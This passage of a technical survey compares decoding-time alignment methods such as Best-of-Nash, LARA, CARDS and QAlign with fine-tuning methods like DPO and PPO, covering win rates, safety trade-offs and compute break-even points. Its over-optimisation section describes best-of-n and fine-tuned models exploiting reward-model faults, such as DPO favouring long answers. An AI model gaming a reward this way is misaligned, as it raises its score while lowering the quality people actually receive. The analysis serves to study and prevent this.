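A reward model gives each response a single number, so its preferences can't run in a circle. A group's preferences can: a majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, therefore use a preference model, which reads two responses and estimates how often people would choose one over the other. Their method, Best-of-Nash, has three steps:

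1. The reference model writes N responses.
2. The preference model compares every pair, which means 2,016 comparisons for N = 64.
3. A program finds the mixture of responses that no candidate beats more than half the time, and returns one response drawn from it.

In the circular example, with equal majorities, the mixture gives A, B and C a third each. Such a mixture is called a Nash equilibrium, and an opponent can't exploit a player who uses it. If one response beats all the others, the program returns that response. This happened in 73.8% of the sets of 64 responses that Hosseini and colleagues examined.

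An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model generated responses to 100 prompts from each of three datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared each response with the dataset's reference answer in both orders, and a win counted only if it chose the same response both times. On TLDR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise, the win rate rose from 62.9% with one response to 73.5% with 64, counting draws as half. That approached the win rate of a version of the same model fine-tuned with DPO. The $n/(n+1)$ formula does not apply here because the responses were compared with reference answers and the judge was a separate model.

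The gains were larger on the other two datasets, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2 and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that comparing these results with DPO would be unfair, because the DPO model had trained on both datasets. The TLDR comparison avoids this problem but may put DPO at a disadvantage, since the DPO model may never have trained on summaries. If so, its score on TLDR is weak evidence of what fine-tuning for summaries could achieve. With only 100 prompts, the win rates also have standard errors of up to about 4 points.

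A further experiment used the same preference model for decoding and fine-tuning. It fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on the task with Nash-MD, a training method that also aims for the equilibrium.

| Method on HelpSteer2 | Win rate, draws as half |
|---|---|
| No alignment | 34.2% |
| Fine-tuned with Nash-MD | 41.5% |
| Best-of-Nash, 64 responses | 50.5% |
| Nash Mirror Descent, 64 responses | 52.0% |

Nash Mirror Descent approximates the equilibrium through repeated small updates. Both decoding methods clearly beat the fine-tuned model, but that model was trained for only one epoch at a single learning rate and wrote one response per prompt. Better training might have narrowed the gap. Still, the result shows that a very small model can often write at least one good response in 64 attempts, and that this fine-tuning run did not make the model's first attempt equally good.

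Most of the improvement came from having many responses to choose from. In another test, with 128 responses from the 8-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 47.0% for a single random response, 64.0% for ordinary best-of-n and 68.0% for Best-of-Nash. Hosseini and colleagues trained the reward model and the preference model on the same data, so Best-of-Nash's extra 4 points may come from comparing pairs of responses, although they could also be due to chance.

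### Helpfulness under a limit on harm

Fine-tuning keeps a lead in a comparison that measures helpfulness and harm separately. Safe-RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. It maximises the reward while holding the average cost below a set limit. SafeDPO pursues the same aim by training directly on comparisons. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, bring this idea to decoding with a method called LARA, which scores each response by

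$$r_\lambda(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y),$$

where $c$ is the cost and $\lambda$ is the weight on avoiding harm.

Suppose a harmful response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a harmless one has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0. The harmful response scores higher when $\lambda$ is zero, but when $\lambda$ is 0.6 it scores 1.8 and the harmless one scores 2. To choose $\lambda$, LARA samples several responses to a small set of prompts and estimates the average cost under the target distribution. Raising $\lambda$ never increases that cost, so a simple search finds the smallest value that satisfies the cost limit. For the Llama model in the experiments, this value was 0.6.

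The resulting score can guide any decoding method, but its guarantee of meeting the limit on average applies to the distribution over complete responses. Methods that choose one token at a time do not sample exactly from that distribution, so Chittepu and colleagues describe the score as only a heuristic in those methods.

One experiment compared the methods on Llama-3.2-3B with 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. Two 7-billion-parameter models scored the responses, and GPT-4o-mini rated them separately. Safe-RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in both sets of ratings. By the two models' scores, best-of-n with LARA's score had the best balance among the decoding methods, and it was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. GPT-4o-mini rated it about the same as SafeDPO.

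The tokenwise methods did worse. The scoring models rated them less helpful than the unaligned model, though also less harmful. A method can produce that pattern by giving cautious, uninformative replies, so measuring harm alone would have made the tokenwise methods look successful.

The measured effect of $\lambda$ depended on the judge. By the scoring models' ratings, best-of-n with no penalty gave highly harmful responses, and a $\lambda$ of 2 reduced helpfulness while adding little safety. GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed with $\lambda$. Chittepu and colleagues found that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models, and they infer that it judged both as one general quality. They therefore prefer the scoring models for measuring the trade-off. Safe-RLHF ranked first with either judge.

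### Where Controlled Decoding fails

Guided decoding can also fail to improve a model. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied Controlled Decoding and ARGS to Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct. They measured the average reward on the helpful-and-harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF) and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) datasets.

| Model and dataset | No guidance | Controlled Decoding | ARGS |
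|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | No improvement | 1.87 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, SHP | 1.62 | No improvement | 2.97 |

Controlled Decoding also failed on Llama with the original reward, so Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the method itself rather than to their reshaping of the reward. ARGS raised the same model's reward using the same reward model, which shows that Llama can be steered. One possible cause of the failure is that Controlled Decoding relies on a separately trained guide, which ARGS does not use, and a guide that learns poorly cannot guide decoding well. The gains from ARGS also warrant some caution, because the reward model that guided it also scored its outputs.

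Controlled Decoding's results elsewhere are just as uneven. It performed worse than ARGS in both of Rashid and colleagues' papers, but Chittepu and colleagues found its CD-Q version the strongest of the tokenwise methods. They credit its value function, though they used their own implementation because no code was available online. This disagreement suggests that how the guide is trained matters as much as the decoding rule. A developer can't assume that a guide that works for one model will work equally well for another.

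### How over-optimisation arises in both approaches

The experiments so far test how much a method can gain from a reward model. Optimizing harder against that model eventually lowers real quality, even while the model's score continues to rise. Hosseini and colleagues cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton's study, among others, as showing that this happens in best-of-n as the number of samples grows.

For example, suppose one in 100 of the reference model's responses contains a certain fault. The reward model gives these responses the highest score, although people would always reject them, and it ranks all other responses correctly. Best-of-n then returns a faulty response whenever its samples include one. The table gives best-of-n's win rate against a single response without the fault.

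| n | Win rate according to the reward model | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 8 | 89.7% | 82.0% |
| 16 | 95.0% | 80.1% |
| 64 | 99.2% | 51.8% |
| 256 | 99.97% | 7.6% |

The win rate as judged by people is $0.99^n \times n/(n+1)$, which peaks at 82% with nine or ten samples. Beyond that, it falls because the growing chance of drawing a faulty response outweighs the improvement among the good ones. The reward model's scores keep rising, so a developer who looked only at them would miss the decline.

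Fine-tuning has the same problem, but it depends on beta instead of n. Suppose the faulty responses score one point above all the others, which have equal rewards. In the shared objective's target distribution, faulty responses make up 2.7% of the output at a beta of 1, 60% at 0.2 and 99.6% at 0.1. Methods without a separate reward model can also have this problem. For example, a model trained with DPO can learn to write long answers if longer answers tended to win in its training comparisons.

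The methods differ in how much more common they can make a rare fault. Best-of-64 can make a response at most 64 times as frequent, so a fault that occurs once in a million responses would occur at most 64 times in a million. Under the target distribution, the same fault would make up 99.8% of the output at a beta of 0.05 if its reward were one point higher than that of other responses. Reinforcement learning would have to sample the fault before reinforcing it, but a long training run samples many responses, and each time the fault is rewarded it becomes more likely to appear again. Best-of-n avoids this build-up because it samples from the same reference model for every prompt. Tokenwise guidance has no such limit on how frequent a fault can become, because it can favour the faulty response at every token.

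### Why rare responses are risky

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about the responses that matter. Suppose its typical error, measured as the root mean square over the reference model's responses, is $\varepsilon$. All of this error could lie in one response with reference probability $p$. The error for that response would then be

$$e = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{p}},$$

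because $p e^2$ must equal $\varepsilon^2$. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the score of a response that occurs once in 100 samples could be wrong by 1 point. For one that occurs once in 10,000, the error could be 10 points.

Theorists call $1/p$ the coverage of that response. For a whole distribution, coverage is the average ratio of new to reference probability over the responses that the new distribution gives. Despite the name, high coverage means that the reference model covers those responses poorly. Hosseini and colleagues report a 2025 proof by Huang and colleagues that the best achievable guarantee for decoding with an imperfect reward model has an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ times the square root of coverage. Ordinary best-of-n does not reach that guarantee. Huang and colleagues proposed an alternative that penalises the ratio of new to reference probability more heavily than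 KL divergence does, and so discounts high scores for rare responses more.

The guarantee is weaker with a preference model because the error is proportional to coverage itself. A preference model scores pairs of responses. If a rare response has probability $p$, two independent samples are both that response with probability $p^2$, so the error on that pair could be as large as $\varepsilon/p$. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no decoding method can do better in general. They construct two cases in which the preference model's outputs are identical but people prefer different responses. A method that uses only those outputs can't distinguish the cases, so it must do badly in at least one. A model fine-tuned only on the same outputs would have the same problem.

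Better data on the responses that a method returns would reduce the error directly. Another defence, which Wang and colleagues build on, is to limit the reward. They keep every reward between 0 and a maximum $B$, so the alignment step can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of $e^{B/\beta}$. With $B = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, that factor is about 20, whatever the original score.

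A limit on how far a model can move from its reference model can, on its own, leave the reference model's habits in place. In one example, the reference model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. The user assigns a reward of 1 to the slanted answer and 2 to the neutral one. At a beta of 1, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%. If the rewards are 0 and 3 instead, it rises to 69%.

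Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward within the limit gives the maximum to every response above a threshold and nothing to those below. The right threshold for a prompt equals the average value the user gets from the resulting distribution. They estimate this average from ten sampled responses. In practice they smooth the step, since a small error near the threshold would otherwise change the reward from nothing to the maximum.

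The smoothed reward raised the average original reward in all six combinations tested, for instance from 3.10 to 3.37 for Controlled Decoding with Qwen3-8B on SHP. On average, GPT-4 rated the new responses at least as good as those from the same decoder with the unshaped reward 66.8% of the time. That figure includes ties, so the improvement in quality is smaller than it may appear. The derivation applies equally to fine-tuning, but the experiments cover only decoding.

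### What a fair test would hold equal

For a fair comparison, fine-tuning and decoding-time methods should start from the same model and learn from the same preference data, including data for the tested task. A DPO model released for another purpose may have been trained on too much or too little of the test material. The guide model should also be the same size as the fine-tuned model, unless the test is about small guides.

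A fair comparison puts equal effort into tuning each method. If DPO were run with a single beta and best-of-n with a carefully chosen n, the results would reflect the difference in tuning as much as the difference in method. Comparing several settings of each is more informative, with quality plotted against KL divergence, estimated the same way for both. Over-optimisation would then appear as a fall in quality as KL divergence increases, provided the judge did not also supply the reward.

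People would be the best judges of whether decoding-time methods align a model as well as fine-tuning. If a model has to judge instead, it should be unrelated to the reward model and be shown each pair of responses in both orders. Researchers should report response length alongside the win rate and repeat the comparison against more than one opponent, since Xu and colleagues' ranking changed with the opponent.

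Comparisons should account for the number of responses each model generates. A frozen model that generates 64 responses, of which the best is kept, uses more computation than a fine-tuned model that generates one. Keeping the best of 64 from the fine-tuned model as well would show whether training still adds anything after selection.

Finally, the test needs enough prompts. When two methods are nearly equal, reliably detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points takes 100 prompts, a difference of about 6 points takes 300, and a difference of 3 points takes about 1,100. Xu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter experiment comes closest to meeting these conditions, because GenARM and DPO shared a starting model, used the same data and were trained similarly. It is good evidence that guided decoding can come within a few points of DPO at that size, but it cannot establish which is better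 with only 300 prompts and a single judge.

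## What each approach costs, and when training pays for itself

GenARM and DPO aligned a 7-billion-parameter model about equally well, so a developer could reasonably choose between them based on cost. Because only decoding-time alignment adds computation to every response, which method is cheaper depends on how many responses the model will generate.

Decoding-time alignment usually requires training too, for the guide or reward model. In *PAD*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a method that adapts responses to a user's stated preferences "without requiring additional training". This means that they do not train the language model itself, but they did train the guide model for three epochs on four H100 GPUs.

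### Counting operations

A model with $P$ weights needs about $2P$ arithmetic operations to process one token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training needs about $6P$ per token. The forward pass uses $2P$ and the backward pass uses $4P$, half to carry the error signal back through the layers and half to compute how each weight should change.

Training a guide or reward model with $G$ weights therefore takes about $6G$ floating-point operations per token. DPO takes about $8P$, since the frozen reference model also has to process every response. PPO takes $20P$ if its four networks are the same size and each response is used for one update. Generating a token takes $2P$, processing it takes $2P$ each for the reward model, reference model and value network, and updating the language model and value network takes $6P$ each. GRPO has no value network, so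 it takes about $12P$.

Suppose a developer has 60,000 comparisons, each with two responses of 500 tokens, and trains on them once. Leaving prompts aside for now, that makes 120,000 responses, or 60 million tokens. Full DPO on an 8-billion-parameter (8B) model then takes

$$8 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (6 \times 10^7) = 3.84 \times 10^{18}$$

operations, and training a guide model of the same size takes $2.88 \times 10^{18}$. At 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible sustained speed for one H100, DPO would take 2.7 hours and the guide 2 hours. Choosing guided decoding saves a quarter of the training computation in this case, not all of it.

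### The break-even point

The developer recovers the extra cost of fine-tuning a little with each response. The break-even number of responses is

$$N^* = \frac{\text{training cost of fine-tuning} - \text{training cost of the guide}}{\text{extra decoding cost per response}}.$$

A guide that scores the whole vocabulary in one call, as in GenARM and FaRMA, adds $2G$ operations per token. For an 8B guide and a 500-token response, that is $8 \times 10^{12}$ operations. Training took $0.96 \times 10^{18}$ fewer operations than full DPO, so full DPO uses less total compute after 120,000 responses.

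If the responses in training and in use have the same average length, that length cancels. With $M$ responses in the training data, the formula becomes

$$N^* = M\left(\frac{4P}{G} - 3\right).$$

If the guide is as large as the language model, DPO breaks even once the model has generated as many responses as were used in training. A smaller guide delays the break-even point. If the guide is more than a third larger than the language model, DPO uses less compute from the start.

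Best-of-16 adds more computation to each response. The language model writes 15 extra responses, and the reward model processes all 16. With two 8B models, that is 31 extra passes over a 500-token response, or $2.48 \times 10^{14}$ operations. The table gives the same calculation for a 70-billion-parameter (70B) language model with the same 8B guide or reward model.

| | 8B language model | 70B language model |
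|---|---|---|
| Full DPO training | $3.84 \times 10^{18}$ | $33.6 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Training the 8B guide or reward model | $2.88 \times 10^{18}$ | $2.88 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Extra operations per guided response | $8 \times 10^{12}$ | $8 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Extra operations per best-of-16 response | $2.48 \times 10^{14}$ | $1.18 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Responses until DPO is cheaper than guided decoding | 120,000 | 3.84 million |
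| Responses until DPO is cheaper than best-of-16 | 3,900 | 26,000 |

A service with 10,000 users who each ask 12 questions a day generates 120,000 responses in one day. A researcher testing a reward function on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 stays well below every number in the table. Decoding therefore uses less compute for experiments and for products with few users, while fine-tuning uses less for popular products that keep the same reward.

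The figure of 3.84 million assumes that both methods give equally good responses, but GenARM's 7B guide achieved only part of DPO's gain on a 70B model. A 70B guide might do better, though it would bring the break-even point back to 120,000 responses.

Decoding also compares better with DPO when a project needs several training runs or several aligned models. The calculation assumes one DPO training run, but developers often train at several betas and keep the best model. With five runs, the break-even point on the 8B model rises from 120,000 to about 2 million responses, though a method such as DeRa can replace most of those runs. A developer aligning several models may be able to reuse one guide without retraining it, as Chen and colleagues did with models from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. If one guide served three 8B models that would otherwise each need DPO, the break-even point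 would be about 1.1 million responses across the three. Researchers still disagree about how well guides transfer in general.

### LoRA, and reward models that already exist

LoRA reduces training compute because it does not calculate updates for the frozen weights. The error signal still has to pass through all the layers, so compute per token falls only from $6P$ to about $4P$. DPO with LoRA then needs about $6P$ including the reference model, the same as fully training a guide of the same size. Guided decoding therefore saves no compute in training, and fine-tuning uses less in total from the first response. If the developer also trains the guide with LoRA, the difference returns to $2P$ and the break-even point to 120,000.

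A suitable reward model may also exist already, perhaps because another team has published one. The decoding side then has no training bill.

| What the developer has to train | 8B, guided decoding | 8B, best-of-16 | 70B, guided decoding | 70B, best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DPO, or a full guide | 120,000 | 3,900 | 3.84 million | 26,000 |
| LoRA DPO, or a full guide | 0 | 0 | 2.79 million | 19,000 |
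| LoRA DPO, or a LoRA guide | 120,000 | 3,900 | 2.91 million | 20,000 |
| Full DPO, or nothing | 480,000 | 15,500 | 4.2 million | 28,500 |
| LoRA DPO, or nothing | 360,000 | 11,600 | 3.15 million | 21,400 |

The last two rows somewhat understate the compute that guided decoding needs. Most existing reward models score one text at a time and so suit ARGS, which needs 10 passes per token rather than one to score 10 candidates. With ARGS, full DPO would use less total compute after 48,000 responses from the 8B model, rather than 480,000. Even if running the reward model took no compute, DPO would break even with best-of-16 after about 15,500 responses, because generating 16 responses takes so much compute.

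PPO also needs a reward model, so the compute to train one cancels out of the comparison. Suppose PPO generates one 500-token response for each of 60,000 prompts and uses it for one update. At $20P$ operations per token, this takes $4.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations for an 8B model, and PPO uses less total compute than a one-call guide of the same size after 600,000 responses. Real PPO runs may use each response for several updates, which would raise the break-even point.

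The same method shows when training a model to imitate best-of-n saves compute. Generating and scoring eight responses for each of 60,000 prompts takes $7.68 \times 10^{18}$ operations with two 8B models. Training on the best and worst of each eight, with a frozen reference model, adds $3.84 \times 10^{18}$. Running best-of-8 for every user takes $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ extra operations per response, so training uses less compute overall after 96,000 responses.

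### What operation counts leave out

An operation takes far longer during generation than during training. In training, the GPU processes thousands of tokens together and uses each weight many times after reading it from memory. In generation, each token depends on the one before it, so the GPU must reread all the weights at every step.

An 8B model with two bytes per weight occupies 16 GB. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes at least 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for a single token takes 0.04 milliseconds at the speed assumed above. For one user on an otherwise idle GPU, a guide of this size would add about 2.4 seconds to a 500-token response, rather than the 0.02 seconds estimated from arithmetic alone.

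This lowers the break-even point. In the main example, DPO's extra operations take 2,400 seconds of training. If guided decoding takes 2.4 seconds of GPU time per response, DPO uses less GPU time overall after about 1,000 responses, not 120,000. A busy service can process many requests in one batch, so they share each reading of the weights. With 64 requests at a time, the break-even point is about 64,000 responses. It reaches 120,000 only with roughly 120 requests at a time, when arithmetic becomes the limit.

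Batching can also make the decoding method with more operations the faster one. Best-of-16 needs 31 times as many extra operations as guided decoding with a one-call guide, but its 16 responses don't depend on one another, so an idle H100 can generate them together in little more time than one. The reward model can then score them in parallel in about 0.3 seconds. The user waits less than with a guide that has to run after every token, although no text can appear until the longest of the 16 responses is finished. On a fully loaded GPU, the extra responses take capacity from other users, so the operation count is again a good measure of cost.

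Prompt length doesn't change the break-even point if it is similar in training and use, because it increases the computation for both in the same proportion. But if the training comparisons have short prompts and users later submit 2,000-token documents, the guide has to process each document too. The extra computation per 500-token response then rises fivefold, and the break-even point for the 8B model falls from 120,000 responses to 24,000. Long responses have a similar effect. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer and the guide has to process all of them, training breaks even after a tenth as many responses.

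The $2P$ rule also omits attention, the part of the network that compares each token with the earlier ones. Khanov and colleagues include it in their analysis of ARGS. If the program stores its earlier calculations, attention for each new token takes time proportional to the length of the text so far, and with $k$ candidates the reward model does this work $k$ times. In a typical 8B design, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, attention adds less than a tenth to the $2P$ at 2,500 tokens and doubles the total at about 30,000.

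Limited memory can rule out an approach even when the computation is affordable. A common setup for full training needs about 16 bytes per weight for the weights, gradients and optimiser statistics. That is 128 GB for an 8B guide and 1.1 terabytes for a 70B language model, which requires at least 14 H100s with 80 GB each. A small laboratory may be able to pay for the 23 or so GPU-hours that 70B DPO takes in the example, but still lack the machines. LoRA needs far less memory, since the 70B model's frozen weights occupy 140 GB and the trained matrices need little more. Guided decoding also needs less memory for training, but the guide occupies memory for as long as the service runs, leaving less room for batching users' requests.

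### Measured times and memory

Published measurements use different models, hardware and baselines, so a ratio means little without those details. The table compares each method's running time with that of ordinary decoding in the same experiment.

| Method | Language model | Guide or reward model | Hardware | Time relative to ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, 10 candidates | OPT-2.7b | OPT-125m or OPT-350m | A6000 or A100 | 1.9 |
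| PAD, greedy | Llama-3-8B | 8B | One H100 | 2.1 |
| PAD, sampling | Llama-3-8B | 8B | One H100 | 3.0 |
| Best-of-10 | Llama-3-8B | 8B | One H100 | 10.4 |
| FaRMA | Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | A40 or A100 | 2.5 |
| ARGS, 10 candidates | Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | A40 or A100 | 16 |
| FaRMA | Zephyr-7B | 7B | A40 or A100 | 2.2 |
| ARGS | Zephyr-7B | 7B | A40 or A100 | 9.6 |

The figures for ARGS range from 1.9 to 16, and much of the gap is due to the size of the reward model. Khanov and colleagues used reward models with at most 13% as many weights as the language model. Ten passes through OPT-350m plus one through OPT-2.7b should take 2.3 times as many operations as OPT-2.7b alone, and with OPT-125m the ratio should be 1.5. They measured 1.9, which is between the two. Rashid and colleagues used a reward model as large as the language model, which should take 11 times as many operations. They measured 16,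 perhaps because their implementation scored candidates separately or repeated earlier calculations.

ARGS adds little decoding time only if the reward model is small or the scoring runs efficiently in parallel, and Khanov and colleagues recommend both. In their experiment, ARGS took longer but achieved a 6.8% higher average reward.

FaRMA took 2.99 seconds for an average summary, compared with 19.4 seconds for earlier guided methods. A one-call guide as large as the model it guides should at least double ordinary decoding time, and FaRMA's ratios are close to that. Rashid and colleagues report the baseline as 2 minutes for 100 summaries, rounded to the nearest minute, so the true ratio for the 1B model could be from 2 to 3.3. In dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, 50 responses took 2 minutes with ordinary decoding, 5 with a full-size FaRMA guide and 3 with a half-size one.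 The full-size guide raised the average reward from 1.18 to 1.80, and the half-size guide raised it to 1.41.

The fine-tuned models ran as fast as the original. On the summaries, DPO had an average reward of 2.08 and PPO 2.05, both the same as FaRMA's within the error. DPO and PPO each took 2 minutes to generate 100 responses, while FaRMA took 5.

Rashid and colleagues say that training a reward model takes fewer resources than fine-tuning a language model of the same size, but their own training times do not support this for DPO with LoRA.

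| Task | FaRMA guide | DPO with LoRA | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 280 GPU-minutes | 150 GPU-minutes | A40 |
| Dialogue | 440 GPU-minutes | 152 GPU-minutes | A40 |
| UltraFeedback | 356 GPU-minutes | 223 GPU-minutes | A100 |

The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the paper lists LoRA settings only for DPO and the guides were trained on four GPUs at once, which wastes some time on communication. Still, the cost model predicted that LoRA DPO would cost no more than a fully trained guide, and here it cost much less. In these experiments, fine-tuning cost less both before the first response and for each response afterwards, so there was no break-even point.

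PAD's guide added 17,095 MB, about the size of a second 8B model, to the 16,950 MB that the language model needed by itself. Greedy decoding took 120 seconds on the test without PAD and 256 seconds with it. The sampling version took 358 seconds. Drawing a token at random adds almost no arithmetic, so the extra time probably comes from the implementation or from longer responses.

Best-of-10 took 1,250 seconds in the same test, which suggests that the program generated the responses one after another. Greedy PAD took a fifth of that time and scored higher on average for helpfulness (1.34 compared with 1.21) but slightly lower for harmlessness. A batched best-of-10 would have used about as many operations but could have finished much sooner, so these times are a better guide to total computation than to how long a user would wait.

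### Rejecting bad text early

Best-of-n spends most of its computation on responses that it discards. Some of them go wrong in the first sentence, but the language model still completes them. CARDS scores the text in short segments and discards a poor segment before continuing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, describe the procedure:

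1. The language model writes tokens until it becomes uncertain about the next one, which marks the end of a segment.
2. The reward model scores the response up to that point.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, CARDS keeps the segment. If the score falls short, CARDS keeps it only with some probability and otherwise has the model write another segment in its place.

Entropy measures uncertainty and is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. For LLaMA-7B, the cutoff was 3.0, about the entropy of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Li and colleagues advise choosing a cutoff that divides each response into 5 to 10 segments. They found that these segments end at natural breaks in meaning, where an ordinary reward model rates unfinished text more reliably than it does after a fixed number of tokens.

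A segment that scores $d$ points below the threshold is accepted with probability $\exp(-d/\beta)$. With their $\beta$ of 0.7, a segment 0.7 points below the threshold has a 37% chance of being accepted, and one 1.4 points below has a 14% chance. The threshold rises as the response grows, because longer texts tend to receive higher scores.

An idealised case shows how much early rejection can save. Suppose a response has eight segments and each attempt at a segment is acceptable one time in four, independently of the others. A complete response with eight acceptable segments would appear once in 65,536 attempts on average. If the decoder rejects each bad segment at once, it needs to generate an average of 32 segments, the length of four responses. The practical saving is far smaller because segments depend on one another and best-of-n does not require every part to be good.

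Li and colleagues measured it with responses of up to 128 tokens on a single A6000 or L40S GPU.

| Method, with LLaMA-7B | Language model calls per response | Reward model calls per response | Minutes for 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
| ARGS, 40 candidates | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
| TreeBoN | 856 | 45 | 96.2 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |

TreeBoN, another method that works in segments, extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most promising ones. CARDS took about 68% less time than best-of-20 or ARGS, and 21% less than TreeBoN. GPT-4 also rated CARDS higher in quality, giving it an average of 6.28 out of 10, compared with 5.82 for ARGS and 5.80 for best-of-n.

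The reduction is relative to methods that use a lot of compute. Li and colleagues don't report a time for ordinary decoding, but a twentieth of best-of-20's time would be about 12 minutes, and CARDS took roughly six and a half times that. With this ratio of calls, and a reward model that reads each segment once, full DPO on an 8B model would use less total compute than CARDS after about 10,000 responses. If the reward model already existed, the break-even point would be about 40,000 responses.

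The time CARDS takes also depends on its target reward. When Rashid and colleagues tested it on summaries with the target set to DPO's average reward, 100 responses took 17 minutes. Higher targets produced higher rewards but took much longer.

| Target reward | Average reward | Minutes for 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 2.08 | 1.73 | 17 |
| 4.25 | 2.16 | 45 |
| 8.5 | 2.60 | 78 |

In dialogue, raising the target from 4.25 to 8.5 increased the time from 50 minutes to 110, while the average reward fell from 2.81 to 2.41. A developer therefore has to tune the target, because a badly chosen one wastes computation without improving the responses.

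Early rejection also makes batching harder, because responses reach the ends of their segments at different times and some have to repeat a segment while others move on. Li and colleagues tried a simple solution, which was to end all segments in a batch together based on their average uncertainty. With Mistral-7B, the average reward fell from 12.17 for single responses to 10.78 in batches of two and 9.74 in batches of four. GPT-4's ratings fell less, from 7.66 to 7.41 and 7.48. This is a serious limitation for busy services, which use much larger batches. Li and colleagues suggest a scheduler that lets responses leave the batch as they finish, but had not yet built it into CARDS.

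### Fewer steered tokens, cheaper drafts and partial rewrites

Guidance has little effect on many tokens because the language model is already nearly certain of them. After "The capital of France", the next word is almost certainly "is", and a moderate reward will not change it. Sparse Junction Steering, a 2026 method, applies guidance only where the model is uncertain about the next token.

The saving depends on the kind of guide. If ARGS, with its 10 passes per token, steered only 20% of positions, the reward model would still have to read the other tokens to know the context, which takes one pass each. The average would be

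$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.8$$

passes per token, a reduction of 72%. A one-call guide makes one pass per token either way, so sparse steering saves it no arithmetic. It can still save time, because the guide can read a run of skipped tokens in parallel, just as it reads a prompt, and so load its weights less often.

GSI, or guided speculative inference, a method from 2025, applies the same advantage of reading over writing to the language model. A small draft model writes several versions of the next step in a response. The large model then computes how probable it would have been to write each one, which it can do for all the tokens at once. GSI chooses among the drafts by a corrected reward,

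$$r + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{large}}}{\pi_{\text{small}}},$$

which lowers the score of text that the small model writes more readily than the large one would. This correction makes the choice imitate a selection among the large model's own samples. When even the chosen draft scores too low, the large model writes the step itself.

GSI's advantage comes from replacing many slow, sequential steps with a few parallel ones. It does not reduce the number of operations if the large model processes as many tokens as it would otherwise have generated. The advantage is greatest when memory speed limits generation, and smaller on a GPU that already processes large batches. It also depends on the draft model, since drafts that the large model has to replace are wasted work.

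QAlign, also from 2025, reduces the number of tokens the language model has to generate. It starts with a complete response, picks a random position, keeps the text before it and has the model rewrite the rest. A new version with a higher reward replaces the old one. A version with a lower reward can still replace it, with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the difference in reward divided by beta. The rule also includes a correction for changes in length. Over many repetitions, the distribution of responses approaches $\pi^*$, the target distribution of the shared objective.

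On average, QAlign keeps half of the response at each revision, so one initial response and 30 revisions require generating about as much text as 16 complete responses. For the same computation, QAlign therefore produces 31 candidates and best-of-16 produces 16. QAlign's candidates are less varied, because each shares its opening with the version before it. They also have to be generated one after another. On an idle GPU, best-of-16 could finish in little more than the time of one response, while QAlign would take about 16 times as long. A service can use the capacity QAlign leaves idle for other users' requests, so QAlign is more practical for large overnight jobs than for a conversation in which someone is waiting.

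## What has to be redone when the reward function changes

The break-even points above assume that the reward stays the same. Suppose the service with the 8B model replaces its reward function after every 50,000 responses. DPO and the guide then both need a new training run each time. Full DPO needs 120,000 responses to make up for its extra training compute, so guided decoding uses less compute overall as long as the replacements continue. But a developer who only adjusts an existing reward may not need to train anything.

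The table shows what a developer has to rebuild in five cases. An adapter is the set of added matrices that one LoRA run produces.

| What changes | Best-of-n | Guided decoding with a trained guide | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the reward | Nothing: choose another n | Nothing: change one number | The model, unless DeRa is accurate enough | The adapter, unless DeRa is accurate enough |
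| Weights among known objectives | Nothing: reweight the scores | Nothing, if the guides cover every objective | The model, unless one model per objective exists to combine | The adapter, unless one per objective exists to combine |
| Reward function | The scorer | The guide | The model | The adapter |
| User | The weights, or the scorer | The weights, or the guide | The model, unless it follows stated preferences | The adapter, unless the model follows stated preferences |
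| Reference model | Usually nothing | Nothing if the guide transfers, otherwise the guide | The model | The adapter |

The common claim that decoding-time alignment needs no retraining is true of the first two rows. For a new reward function, best-of-n and ARGS still need no retraining, since they use an ordinary reward model as it is, but Controlled Decoding, FaRMA and GenARM do, because each one's guide was trained for one particular reward.

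The reward's strength is the easiest thing to change, since Controlled Decoding and GenARM each set it with a single number. *REAR* (2026) splits the reward into one part for the question and another for the user's preference, so a developer can rescale the preference part alone during generation.

### Combining objectives with weights

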